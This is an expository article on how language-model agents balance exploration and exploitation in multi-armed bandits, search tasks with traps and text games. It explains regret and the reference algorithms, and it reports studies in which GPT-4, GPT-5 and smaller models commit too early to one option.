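# Exploration failures of language-model agents in multi-armed bandits and text games

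## How a language model acts in a bandit or a text game

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next. Such agents write and run code, search the web, operate customer-service tools and play games. In most of these tasks, the agent starts without knowing which actions work and can find out only by trying some of them. Exploration means trying an action to learn about it, and exploitation means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far. An agent that explores too little can settle permanently on a mediocre option, while one that explores too much keeps trying options it already has good reason to drop.

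Researchers have studied this trade-off in language models mainly with multi-armed bandits and text games. In a bandit, the agent picks repeatedly from a short list of options with uncertain payoffs. In a text game, it types commands into a simulated world it can only partly see. Agents have shown related faults in both, settling on one bandit option before the evidence supports it and repeating game commands that have already failed.

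### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard version, the stochastic bandit. The agent has K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is the horizon. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, independent of earlier rewards. In the simplest case, the Bernoulli bandit, the reward is 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so the mean fully describes each arm.

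The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μ⋆ for the highest mean among the arms, and aₜ for the arm chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. If the best arm has mean 0.6 and the agent spends 30 of 100 rounds on arms with mean 0.4, its regret is 30 × 0.2 = 6. The formula uses means and not the actual payoffs, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not lower regret. For an agent that learns, regret grows more slowly than T and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For an agent stuck on an inferior arm, regret grows in proportion to T.

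The problem is hard because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, compare the agent to a doctor, who observes how a patient responds to one treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to another. The agent's choices therefore determine what data it has. If it underestimates an arm, the error tends to persist, because the agent avoids that arm and gets no new samples to correct the estimate.

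Experiments with language models have reused one family of bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave the best arm a mean reward of 0.5 + Δ/2 and every other arm 0.5 − Δ/2. Their hard problem has five arms and a gap Δ of 0.2, so the means are 0.6 and 0.4. Their easy problem has four arms and a gap of 0.5. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) kept this construction and added problems with 20 arms and with normally distributed rewards.

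### Four reference strategies

The greedy strategy tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Foster and Rakhlin show how it can fail with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so arm 2 is better on average. But with probability 1/4, the first trial of arm 2 gives 0. Its average is then below arm 1's, and the greedy strategy never returns to it, losing an average of 1/4 per round compared with always picking arm 2. More initial trials help, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the probability of this kind of failure can still be on the order of 1/√n after n initial trials of each arm.

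Epsilon-greedy adds forced exploration. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it makes the greedy choice. Every arm keeps receiving samples, so later results eventually outweigh a misleading first one. With a constant ε, however, regret grows linearly, as the survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes. On the hard five-arm problem with ε = 0.1, the random picks alone add an average of 0.1 × 4/5 × 0.2 = 0.016 to regret per round, however much the agent already knows. If ε shrinks over time, regret grows more slowly, roughly as T^(2/3). The random picks still fall equally on all arms, including those that the data show are almost certainly not the best.

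The upper confidence bound strategy, UCB, directs exploration to where the agent knows least. For each arm it computes an index,

average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and it picks the arm with the highest index. The first term stands for exploitation. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as n grows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a simpler bonus, √(1/n), that works well in practice and makes for easy arithmetic. Suppose arm A has paid on 15 of 25 trials and arm B on 2 of 4. Their indices are 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so UCB picks B, although A has the better average. If B then fails twice, its index drops to 0.33 + 0.41 = 0.74, and UCB goes back to A.

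Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, reaches a similar balance through random draws. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. In a Bernoulli bandit, it can start by treating all means between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures on an arm, its distribution for that arm is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). In each round, the agent draws one value per arm from these distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has rarely been tried has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. Foster and Rakhlin explain that the agent chooses each arm with exactly the probability, given the data, that the arm is the best.

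UCB and Thompson sampling both have regret of at most order √(KT log T), which is close to the best any strategy can guarantee. On a fixed problem, their regret grows only logarithmically with T. Most bandit studies of language models compare the models with these two algorithms, and use greedy as the known example of failure.

### One step of the agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to act on anything. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the task description and the history of past actions and results. The model generates a reply, and a parser in the harness extracts an action from it. The environment carries out the action and returns a result, the harness adds that result to the history, and the next step begins.

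An invented bandit prompt might read:

> You have a boat and can fish at one of four spots: north, south, east or west. At each spot a cast catches a fish with a fixed probability that you do not know. You have 50 casts and want to catch as many fish as possible. Your casts so far were north (fish), south (nothing), north (fish) and east (nothing). Where do you cast next? End your reply with the name of one spot on a line of its own.

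The model can reply with only a name, or write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving the name. If the last line reads "west", the environment simulates a cast there and the harness adds "west, nothing" or "west, fish" to the list. If a reply contains no valid name, the harness must ask again or substitute a default, and this choice can affect a study's results.

The model's weights don't change, so the agent can learn about the four spots only from the text of the history. The harness can present that history raw, as above, or summarised: north, 2 casts, average 1.00; south, 1 cast, average 0.00; east, 1 cast, average 0.00; west, no casts. Nie and colleagues note that the raw list grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The summary stays short, and in a stochastic bandit it loses nothing useful, since the order of an arm's rewards carries no information. All four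 reference strategies would cast at west now or soon after, because they have no data on it. A model that keeps answering "north" doesn't complete even the initial pass through the arms that the greedy strategy starts with.

### From scores to words

The model builds its reply out of tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

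pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The number τ is the temperature, which the user can usually set. The decoder, the part of the system that selects tokens, draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this for the next position. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists temperature sampling among the most common.

A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with four tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

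| Token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Second | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Third | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, so the first token is still the most likely even at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most systems simply take the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it is unrelated to the greedy strategy in a bandit. A model that decodes greedily can still choose an arm it has never tried, if that arm's name is its most probable answer.

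A second common setting is top-p, or nucleus, sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to cut off the long tail of improbable tokens. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws a token from the group. In the example, with p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the decoder keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.981, so the fourth cannot be drawn. At temperature 0.5, it keeps only two.

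Studies often report the logarithm of a probability instead of the probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.637 has a log-probability of −0.45 nats, and one with probability 0.019 has −3.96. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Log-probabilities are convenient because an action usually takes several tokens. The probability of the whole string is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities add. The effect of temperature is also easy to calculate, because the difference between two tokens at temperature τ, in nats, is the difference between their logits divided by τ. Two tokens that are 1.15 nats apart at temperature 1 are half that far apart at temperature 2.

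### Text games

In a text game, the player reads a description of the surroundings and types short commands. Suppose a game opens with "You are in a pantry. A door leads north. A clay jar stands on the shelf." The model produces the command "go north", and the game prints "The door is locked." The harness adds both lines to the history and asks for another command. If the model now produces "look in jar", the game prints "There is an iron key in the jar", and the model can try the key on the door. If it produces "go north" again, the game prints the same message, and the history now contains two failed attempts.

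Text games differ from bandits in several ways. They are partly observed. The full state includes distant rooms and the contents of closed containers, such as a key in a jar, but the player sees only a description of what is at hand and has to reconstruct the rest from memory. The game may never list which commands it accepts. Actions change the world, so "go north" fails before the player unlocks the door and succeeds afterwards, and some actions make the game impossible to finish. Points may come only after a long run of correct moves.

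Most of the evidence comes from four families of games. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran all four, together with a faster reimplementation of many TextWorld games, through one minimal harness. The table gives an idea of the scale of the games it selected. The last column is the average number of commands in a known solution.

| Environment | What the player has to do | Games | Solution length |
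|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Find ingredients and cook a meal by a recipe, in computer-generated houses | 10 | 13.7 |
| ALFWorld | Do a household chore, such as putting a clean plate in a cupboard | 12 | 5.8 |
| ScienceWorld | Complete a primary-school science task, such as heating a substance | 30 | 41.7 |
| Jericho | Score points in adventure games that people wrote for human players | 54 | 87.2 |

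ALFWorld's tasks are the shortest, but the game gives no specific reason when a command fails and awards its only point on completion. ScienceWorld often allows several routes to a goal, such as heating something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace. It also lets the player restart after a fatal mistake. Jericho's games vary most in length, from about 17 commands to more than 500. The harness in TALES stops every game after 100 commands and gives the model little beyond the game's text and a suggestion to try "help" when stuck.

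### Measuring exploration

Average reward over a short run may not reveal that an agent has failed to explore, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues defined other statistics for bandits. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never chooses the best arm from round t to the end, and the suffix failure frequency is the share of runs in which this happens. Krishnamurthy and colleagues usually set t at the halfway point. The experimenter can compute this frequency because, unlike the agent, the experimenter knows which arm is best.

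An agent could avoid suffix failures by always choosing arms at random. To detect this, the same researchers take the share of rounds that went to the least-used arm, average it over runs and multiply it by K, the number of arms. This rescaled minimum share is 0 if every run leaves some arm untouched and 1 if all arms get equal use. If the least-used of five arms gets 4 of 100 rounds in every run, the value is 0.2. The greedy fraction is the share of rounds in which the agent picked an arm with the highest average reward so far.

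Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran three of the reference strategies 1,000 times on each problem, with no language model involved. They rescaled reward so that, on average, always choosing a worst arm scores 0 and always choosing the best arm scores 1.

| Problem | Strategy | Median reward | Suffix failures | Rescaled minimum share | Greedy fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 100 rounds | Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
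| | UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| | Thompson | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Hard, 200 rounds | Greedy | 0.60 | 47% | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| | UCB | 0.70 | 2% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| | Thompson | 0.59 | 0% | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Easy, 100 rounds | Greedy | 0.92 | 19% | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| | UCB | 0.88 | 0% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| | Thompson | 0.84 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

On the hard problem with 200 rounds, greedy and Thompson sampling had nearly the same median reward, but greedy abandoned the best arm in almost half of its runs, while Thompson sampling almost never did. On the easy problem, greedy had the higher median reward, although about one in five of its runs failed.

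This has several causes. Thompson sampling loses reward early by exploring and benefits later, whereas a greedy run that happens to find the best arm at the start loses nothing to exploration. The median also contributes, because it doesn't reflect how badly the worst runs did. Finally, the rewards are noisy. Over 100 rounds on the hard problem, chance alone gives a single run's rescaled reward a standard deviation of about 0.25. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about 0.08, roughly the gap between greedy and Thompson sampling at that horizon.

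A longer experiment would separate a stuck agent from UCB and Thompson sampling. An agent stuck on an inferior arm of the hard problem keeps losing 20 units of expected reward every 100 rounds, while the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling flattens out. But every round requires a call to the model, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues limited most of their tests of language models to 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds per setting. Suffix failures show up at that scale. They are strong evidence that the agent will keep losing reward, because an agent that has stopped choosing the best arm gathers no data that could change its estimate of that arm.

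The greedy fraction is harder to interpret because its value under a good strategy depends on the problem. UCB makes the greedy choice in 76% of rounds on the hard problem and in 94% on the easy one, where the best arm soon stands out. A high greedy fraction for a language model could mean either that it explores too little or that the problem is easy.

Another measure, action coverage, applies to text games as well as bandits. It is the share of available actions that the agent has tried at least once. It can identify an agent that never tries some of its options, but the greedy strategy reaches 100% after its initial pass through the arms and can still fail afterwards. In a text game, coverage also depends on which commands the researchers count as available.

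Action entropy measures how evenly the agent's probability is spread over whole actions at a given step. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy is −Σ p(a) ln p(a), summed over the actions. It is 0 nats when one action is certain and ln K when all K are equally likely, which is 1.61 nats for five arms. The entropy of single tokens can be high even when action entropy is low. For example, a model may split its probability between "go north", "walk north" and "head north", which are all the same action. A chain of thought can also be worded differently in each sample and still lead to the same arm every time.

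Loop counts record how often an agent repeats an action, or a sequence of actions, without progress, but the criteria differ between studies. Cui and colleagues go through each game record twice. They first flag any command that the agent keeps repeating word for word even though the game keeps returning an error message. They then flag cycles of identical commands that continue despite repeated feedback. Because they require an exact match, an agent that rephrases a command until the game accepts it does not count as looping. They do not try to count every fruitless step as a failure, because a player who is learning what is possible in an unfamiliar game can look the same as one who is stuck.

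## Early commitment to one option in bandits and search tasks

### How the greedy strategy locks in

On the hard bandit problem, where the best of five arms has a mean of 0.6 and the others 0.4, the greedy strategy can lose the best arm during its initial pass. With probability 0.4 the best arm pays nothing on its only trial, and with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87 at least one of the other four arms pays. The chance of both is

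0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35.

In those runs the greedy strategy never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at 0 while any arm that has given a reward even once keeps an average above 0, however often it fails afterwards. The strategy can still switch among the other arms as their averages change, but they all have a mean of 0.4, so it loses 0.2 of expected reward in every round. Averaged over all runs, the loss is at least 0.07 per round, and a longer horizon doesn't reduce it.

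Simulated greedy runs failed more often than this, 48% of the time, because the strategy can also abandon the best arm later. Suppose that arm gives a reward on its first trial but not on the next two, so its average falls to 1/3. The strategy will never return to it if another arm's average settles near 0.4. On the easy problem, where the best of four arms has a mean of 0.75 and the others 0.25, the same calculation for the initial pass gives 0.25 × (1 − 0.75³) ≈ 0.14, while 19% of simulated runs failed.

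The greedy strategy always picks the option with the highest average reward so far. Each choice therefore looks correct when inspected alone, and the failure to explore is visible only over a whole run.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

The experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues are the starting point for most later work on the question. They used three models that were current at the time: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions that OpenAI released in June 2023, and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They did no training. They changed only the prompt, in five respects with two options each:

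- the story, in which the agent either presses buttons or chooses advertisements to show to users;
- the framing, either neutral or with a hint that the agent should balance exploration and exploitation;
- the history, either raw or summarised;
- the answer, either one arm or a probability distribution over the arms, from which the harness then draws;
- the reasoning, either none or a chain of thought before the answer.

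This makes 32 prompt designs. Each design that asks for a single arm can run at temperature 0 or 1, giving 48 configurations in total. Only GPT-3.5 was tested on all 48, with 20 runs of 100 rounds each. Llama 2 was tested on 32 configurations, on the hard problem alone, with ten runs each. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much as GPT-3.5 and was slower, so its main experiments cover ten configurations with ten runs each, plus a handful of longer tests. The study's best-known finding, that GPT-4 explores properly with only one prompt, therefore comes from a small sample of the possible prompts.

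The table gives GPT-4's results on the hard problem over 100 rounds for the eight configurations that did not use temperature 1, all of which use the button story. For comparison, UCB's values in the last four columns were 0.55, 2%, 0.18 and 0.76.

| Framing | History | Reply | Median reward | Suffix failures | Rescaled minimum share | Greedy fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Raw | Arm only | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
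| Neutral | Raw | Reasoning, then arm | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Neutral | Summary | Arm only | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Hint | Raw | Arm only | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Hint | Summary | Reasoning, then arm | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Hint | Summary | Reasoning with a reminder, then arm | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Neutral | Raw | Distribution only | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Hint | Summary | Reasoning, then distribution | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

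With the basic prompt (first row), half of the runs abandoned the best arm by the midpoint, yet the median reward was higher than UCB's. Most runs either almost never chose the best arm or chose it almost every time, and the second group raised the median. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the basic prompt with 20 runs of 500 rounds, the same two groups appeared, more than 60% of the runs had a suffix failure, and the average reward was now well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

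The last two rows show the opposite fault. When the prompt asked for a distribution over arms, GPT-4 never stopped choosing the best arm, but it kept choosing all five at similar rates. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a uniform-like failure. They ran two such prompts for 200 rounds, with 20 runs each, and the share of the least-used arm did not fall over time as it does under UCB and Thompson sampling. With both prompts, GPT-4 collected enough evidence but made almost no use of it, and it earned much less reward than the two algorithms.

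Only one configuration avoided both faults. It combined the hint, the summarised history and a chain of thought, and repeated the request for reasoning at the end of the prompt. The repetition mattered because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the system prompt asked for it. Without the reminder, the otherwise identical prompt gave a greedy fraction of 0.93 and suffix failures in 30% of runs.

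GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. Llama 2 did worse still, with a suffix failure rate that ranged from about the greedy strategy's to far above it. On the easy problem, most GPT-4 configurations did well, and most made the greedy choice in nearly every round. Their good results are weak evidence of exploration, because very little exploration is enough to avoid the greedy strategy's failures there.

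### Raw against summarised history

Ten runs without a suffix failure don't prove much, since a configuration that fails a quarter of the time would still have no failures in ten runs about once in 18 attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore reran the successful prompt in 40 runs of 200 rounds each, alongside a version that differed only in having the raw history.

| 40 runs of 200 rounds | Median reward | Suffix failures | Rescaled minimum share | Greedy fraction |
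|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 0.65 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Summarised history | 0.54 | 3% | 0.29 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 had five suffix failures with the raw history and one with the summary, which is the main evidence that it needed the history summarized for it. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large in the summary's favour would still occur about one time in ten. The comparison between GPT-4 with the raw history and UCB is firmer, because a strategy that fails 2% of the time would fail five or more times in 40 runs only about once in a thousand experiments. GPT-4 therefore did fail too often with the raw history, but how much the summary helped is uncertain.

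In individual runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 stayed on one arm for long stretches, as the greedy strategy does. With the hint, the reasoning and the raw history, it still had such stretches, but fewer. With the summary instead of the raw history, it switched often and looked much like Thompson sampling, which earns a similarly modest reward at this horizon.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not determine which of the five choices helps by itself, because the changes interact. In the table of eight configurations, the hint alone and the summary alone each had more suffix failures than the basic prompt, yet both are part of the one combination that worked. Each row covers only ten runs, so some of these differences are surely noise.

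### Was GPT-4 too greedy?

Excessive greed may explain early commitment in some of these results. When GPT-4 was given the average rewards and gave no reasoning, it made the greedy choice in 99% of rounds and failed in 60% of runs.

With the basic prompt, however, GPT-4 made the greedy choice in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for UCB. It was committing to arms that did not have the best average. It may have been unable to work out the averages from a list of a hundred results, or it may have chosen the arm that appeared most often in the list, a frequency bias that researchers later measured in Google's Gemma 2 models. In either case, only making the model less greedy would not fix this.

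Krishnamurthy and colleagues also examined single decisions. They generated 30-round histories on the hard problem using uniformly random choices, UCB or Thompson sampling, and showed GPT-3.5 50 histories from each source with four different prompts. They counted how often it picked the arm with the best average (the greedy choice) and how often it picked the arm with the fewest trials. With a summarized history and no reasoning, GPT-3.5 looked too greedy. It made the greedy choice 82% to 94% of the time and almost never chose the least-tried arm when the history came from UCB or Thompson sampling. With the hint and a raw history, it looked too uniform, making the greedy choice only about 20% of the time.

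The other two prompts gave figures within the range of the two algorithms, although both prompts had failed over full runs. The algorithms' figures varied too much with the choice of histories to be a useful benchmark. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of the random histories but in only 9% of the histories that UCB had produced. This kind of test also gives the model a history that a competent algorithm collected, so it cannot reproduce cases where the model's own early choices have left the best arm with one unlucky trial.

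Poor exploitation may be part of the problem, because an agent that misreads its data will sometimes settle on a poor arm even if it has explored enough. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model* (2025) tested how well models pick the best action from data they already have. The models succeeded on small tasks but did worse on moderately sized ones. Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models of the same size from the same provider. Summaries and a Python interpreter also helped, but on non-linear tasks the models still did worse than a simple linear regression.

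### Choosing which peer to trust

GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now several generations old. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The agent had to pass simple sums to one of two peers, A or B, each of which answered correctly with a fixed probability unknown to the agent. Each model did 30 runs of 50 rounds.

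The prompt included most of what had helped GPT-4 in 2024. It contained the number of times the agent had used each peer, each peer's correct answers and success rate, an instruction to reason carefully, and a note that a peer with few trials might deserve more. With success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, UCB usually gave A more of the questions but still tried B. For all three language models, the runs split into two groups, one in which A got close to 50 questions and one in which it got close to none. The models had picked a peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they had picked the weaker one.

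With a gap of 0.1, no strategy could reliably tell the peers apart in 50 rounds. Even if the agent gave each peer 25 questions, the difference between the two observed success rates would have a standard error of about 0.14. Staying with the wrong peer for the whole run lowers the expected score by only five correct answers. These runs are evidence that the models commit without grounds, but poor evidence of how much this hurts their scores. The same two groups appeared when both peers had a success rate of 0.5, where the choice of peer could not affect the expected score and no data could have justified committing to one.

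Choi and colleagues also varied A's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9. In several of these settings, GPT-5 spread its choices more than the other two models did, though much less smoothly than UCB. Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly every question to A even when A's success rate was 0.1 and B's was 0.5. This looks like a preference for the peer named first. An unlucky start can hardly explain it, since the prompt kept listing A's failures.

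One follow-up tested whether Qwen2.5-7B lacked a strategy or the ability to carry one out. The peers now had success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and a run counted as locked in if the agent chose the weaker peer in most of the final ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, half the runs locked in. When the prompt included the UCB formula but the model had to do the calculation itself, lock-in fell to 23% and regret fell by about a third. When a calculator supplied the UCB scores and the model only had to choose, no runs locked in, and regret was almost the same as for UCB without a language model. Knowing the formula helped a model of this size somewhat, but most of the remaining failures came from the arithmetic.

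Choi and colleagues then tested groups of agents that answer questions, read one peer's answer and revise their own. In one experiment, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage, and only two passages were relevant to the question. The passages were reassigned for every question, so no peer was consistently worth consulting. Agents told to explore still tended to settle on one peer. All agents started with an F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, of 0.19. After five exchanges, the agents that chose for themselves scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for agents that picked a peer at random and 0.39 for agents whose peers were selected by a version of UCB. In a second batch of questions, the agents that chose for themselves nearly matched random choice, at 0.30 against 0.31.

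Another group, made up of GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 exchanges. Before any exchange, Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate of GPT-5's three peers, with 35% of questions right against 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. The choice therefore looks less arbitrary than Choi and colleagues suggest in describing it as a collapse onto an early favourite. But GPT-5 missed the change after one exchange, when Mistral was right 46% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 24%. Mistral may well have copied better answers from GPT-5, in which case GPT-5 had little to gain from consulting it, but GPT-5 had almost no data to determine this.

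### Search tasks with traps

In a bandit, bad luck on a few trials can mislead even a careful agent. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses three tasks without random feedback. Each task has a fixed set of hidden solutions, and a query always returns the true value. The agent has a budget of N queries, and its score is the best value it finds, as a share of the best possible. A poor result therefore uses up one query but doesn't lower the score. The tasks are difficult because they contain traps, which are solutions that are easy to find but not very good.

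In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The curve has seven broad hills up to 5 high and one narrow peak 20 high. An agent that climbs the first hill it meets scores about 0.25 or less.

In TreeSearch, the agent moves through a tree of 772 nodes, each with a hidden reward, and may query only nodes next to those it already knows. Of the six entrances near the root, three lead to branches where rewards start high but hardly improve, while the other three lead to branches where rewards start low and climb steadily to the best in the tree.

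MaxSatSearch has 15 true-or-false variables and 120 hidden conditions. Each query tests one setting of the variables and returns the number of conditions it meets. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular variables to have the right values. A setting with only three of the four right meets none of those 80. A random setting gets all four right one time in 16, and an agent that never finds such a setting cannot score above 40/120, or 0.33.

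For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a short program for each task. HillSearch uses 80% of its budget on random points spread evenly over the range, and the rest on points close to the best one so far. TreeSearch picks its next node at random, favoring nodes whose parents gave high rewards. MaxSatSearch uses half its budget on random settings and the other half on changing one variable at a time in the best of them.

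The table gives mean scores over at least 40 runs on one instance of each task. GPT-5 ran at minimum reasoning effort.

| Task | Budget | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 36 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | 48 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 36 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| | 48 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| | 60 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch | 36 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
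| | 48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 scored below the simple program in every row. Its HillSearch score fell when the budget rose from 36 to 48, though with 40 runs a drop of that size could be chance. The averages also combine good runs with bad ones. If a run either finds the narrow peak or stops on an ordinary hill, a mean of 0.72 implies that about a third of the runs missed the peak. Smaller models often did much worse on HillSearch, with scores around 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. But size did not predict scores in TreeSearch, where Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 0.91 with 48 queries.

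According to logs of its failed runs, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries over the range in one HillSearch run and placed the other 42 near hills it had already found. In TreeSearch, it followed whichever branch it had entered to the end, whether good or bad. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few variables at a time, which is a poor way to get four of them right together when getting only some of them right gives no signal.

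JafariRaviz and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini in reasoning mode, the last two at medium effort. Reasoning didn't help consistently. With 48 queries in HillSearch, it raised GPT-5 nano's score from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 0.77 to 0.58 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.59 to 0.29. They did not run the full-size GPT-5 this way, so their results show that it commits early when it answers almost immediately, but not how it searches when it has time to reason.

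### Why several short runs beat one long run

JafariRaviz and colleagues next split the same total budget among two, three or four separate runs and kept the best result. In principle, this cannot beat a single run played as well as possible, because one long run could query the same points and find the same best value. It could also use what it learned early on to choose later queries.

In practice, splitting the query budget into several shorter runs usually helped. With 48 queries in TreeSearch, GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one run and 0.94 in four runs of 12. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.33 to 0.74 in HillSearch with three runs of 16. But Qwen3-4B, already strong in TreeSearch, scored slightly lower there with two or three runs, and GPT-5 gained from two runs in MaxSatSearch but not from three or four.

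In TreeSearch, an agent that picked one of the six branches at random and followed it to the end would enter a good branch half the time. A larger budget wouldn't change that, because the agent would never go back to try another branch. Four separate runs would enter at least one good branch with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, as long as each had enough queries to get far enough down.

The general condition uses q(x), the probability that a run with budget x succeeds. Splitting the budget into p runs raises the chance of at least one success if

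1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x).

JafariRaviz and colleagues assume that the chance of success with x queries is q(x) = c·x^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each additional query adds less than the one before. When success is rare, the chance that at least one of p runs succeeds, with x/p queries each, is roughly p·q(x/p). This equals p^(1−α)·q(x), which is larger than q(x). They prove that for any number of runs there is a threshold below which splitting the queries helps and above which it does not. Qwen3-4B's small losses from splitting in TreeSearch fit this result, since it succeeded nearly every time in a single run.

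When α is smaller, later queries add less and splitting gains more. The gain from splitting is a rough measure of early commitment, because an agent that kept exploring would benefit from its later queries and would do worse if it restarted without its history.

Periodic summaries let an agent start afresh without losing the history. JafariRaviz and colleagues removed the full transcript at regular intervals and let the agent continue from a short hand-off note. They tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, with a budget of 48.

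| Summaries per run | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Agents did better with summaries than without at every number of summaries tested, but they never matched the simple program. In HillSearch, the summaries did more than shorten the text. They listed all points in order, marked the gaps that the agent had not searched, and included a question about whether it might be stuck near a local maximum. Although the summaries contain no information that wasn't in the transcript, as JafariRaviz and colleagues stress, a list of unsearched gaps gives an agent most of what it needs to explore. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of removing the long transcript from the benefit of showing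 the agent where to look next.

### Models released in 2026

None of these experiments tested a leading 2026 model with full reasoning on the five-arm bandit. The closest evidence comes from related tasks and suggests that the newer models differ a good deal.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a task in which participants work towards a goal and can switch when a better one is available. Among models of the previous generation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and just once in each of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39.0 goals on average, close to the human average of 38.6, and GPT-5 completed 36.7.

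In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms meaningful labels and found that informative labels made models explore less. This improved results when the labels matched the payoffs and made results much worse when they did not.

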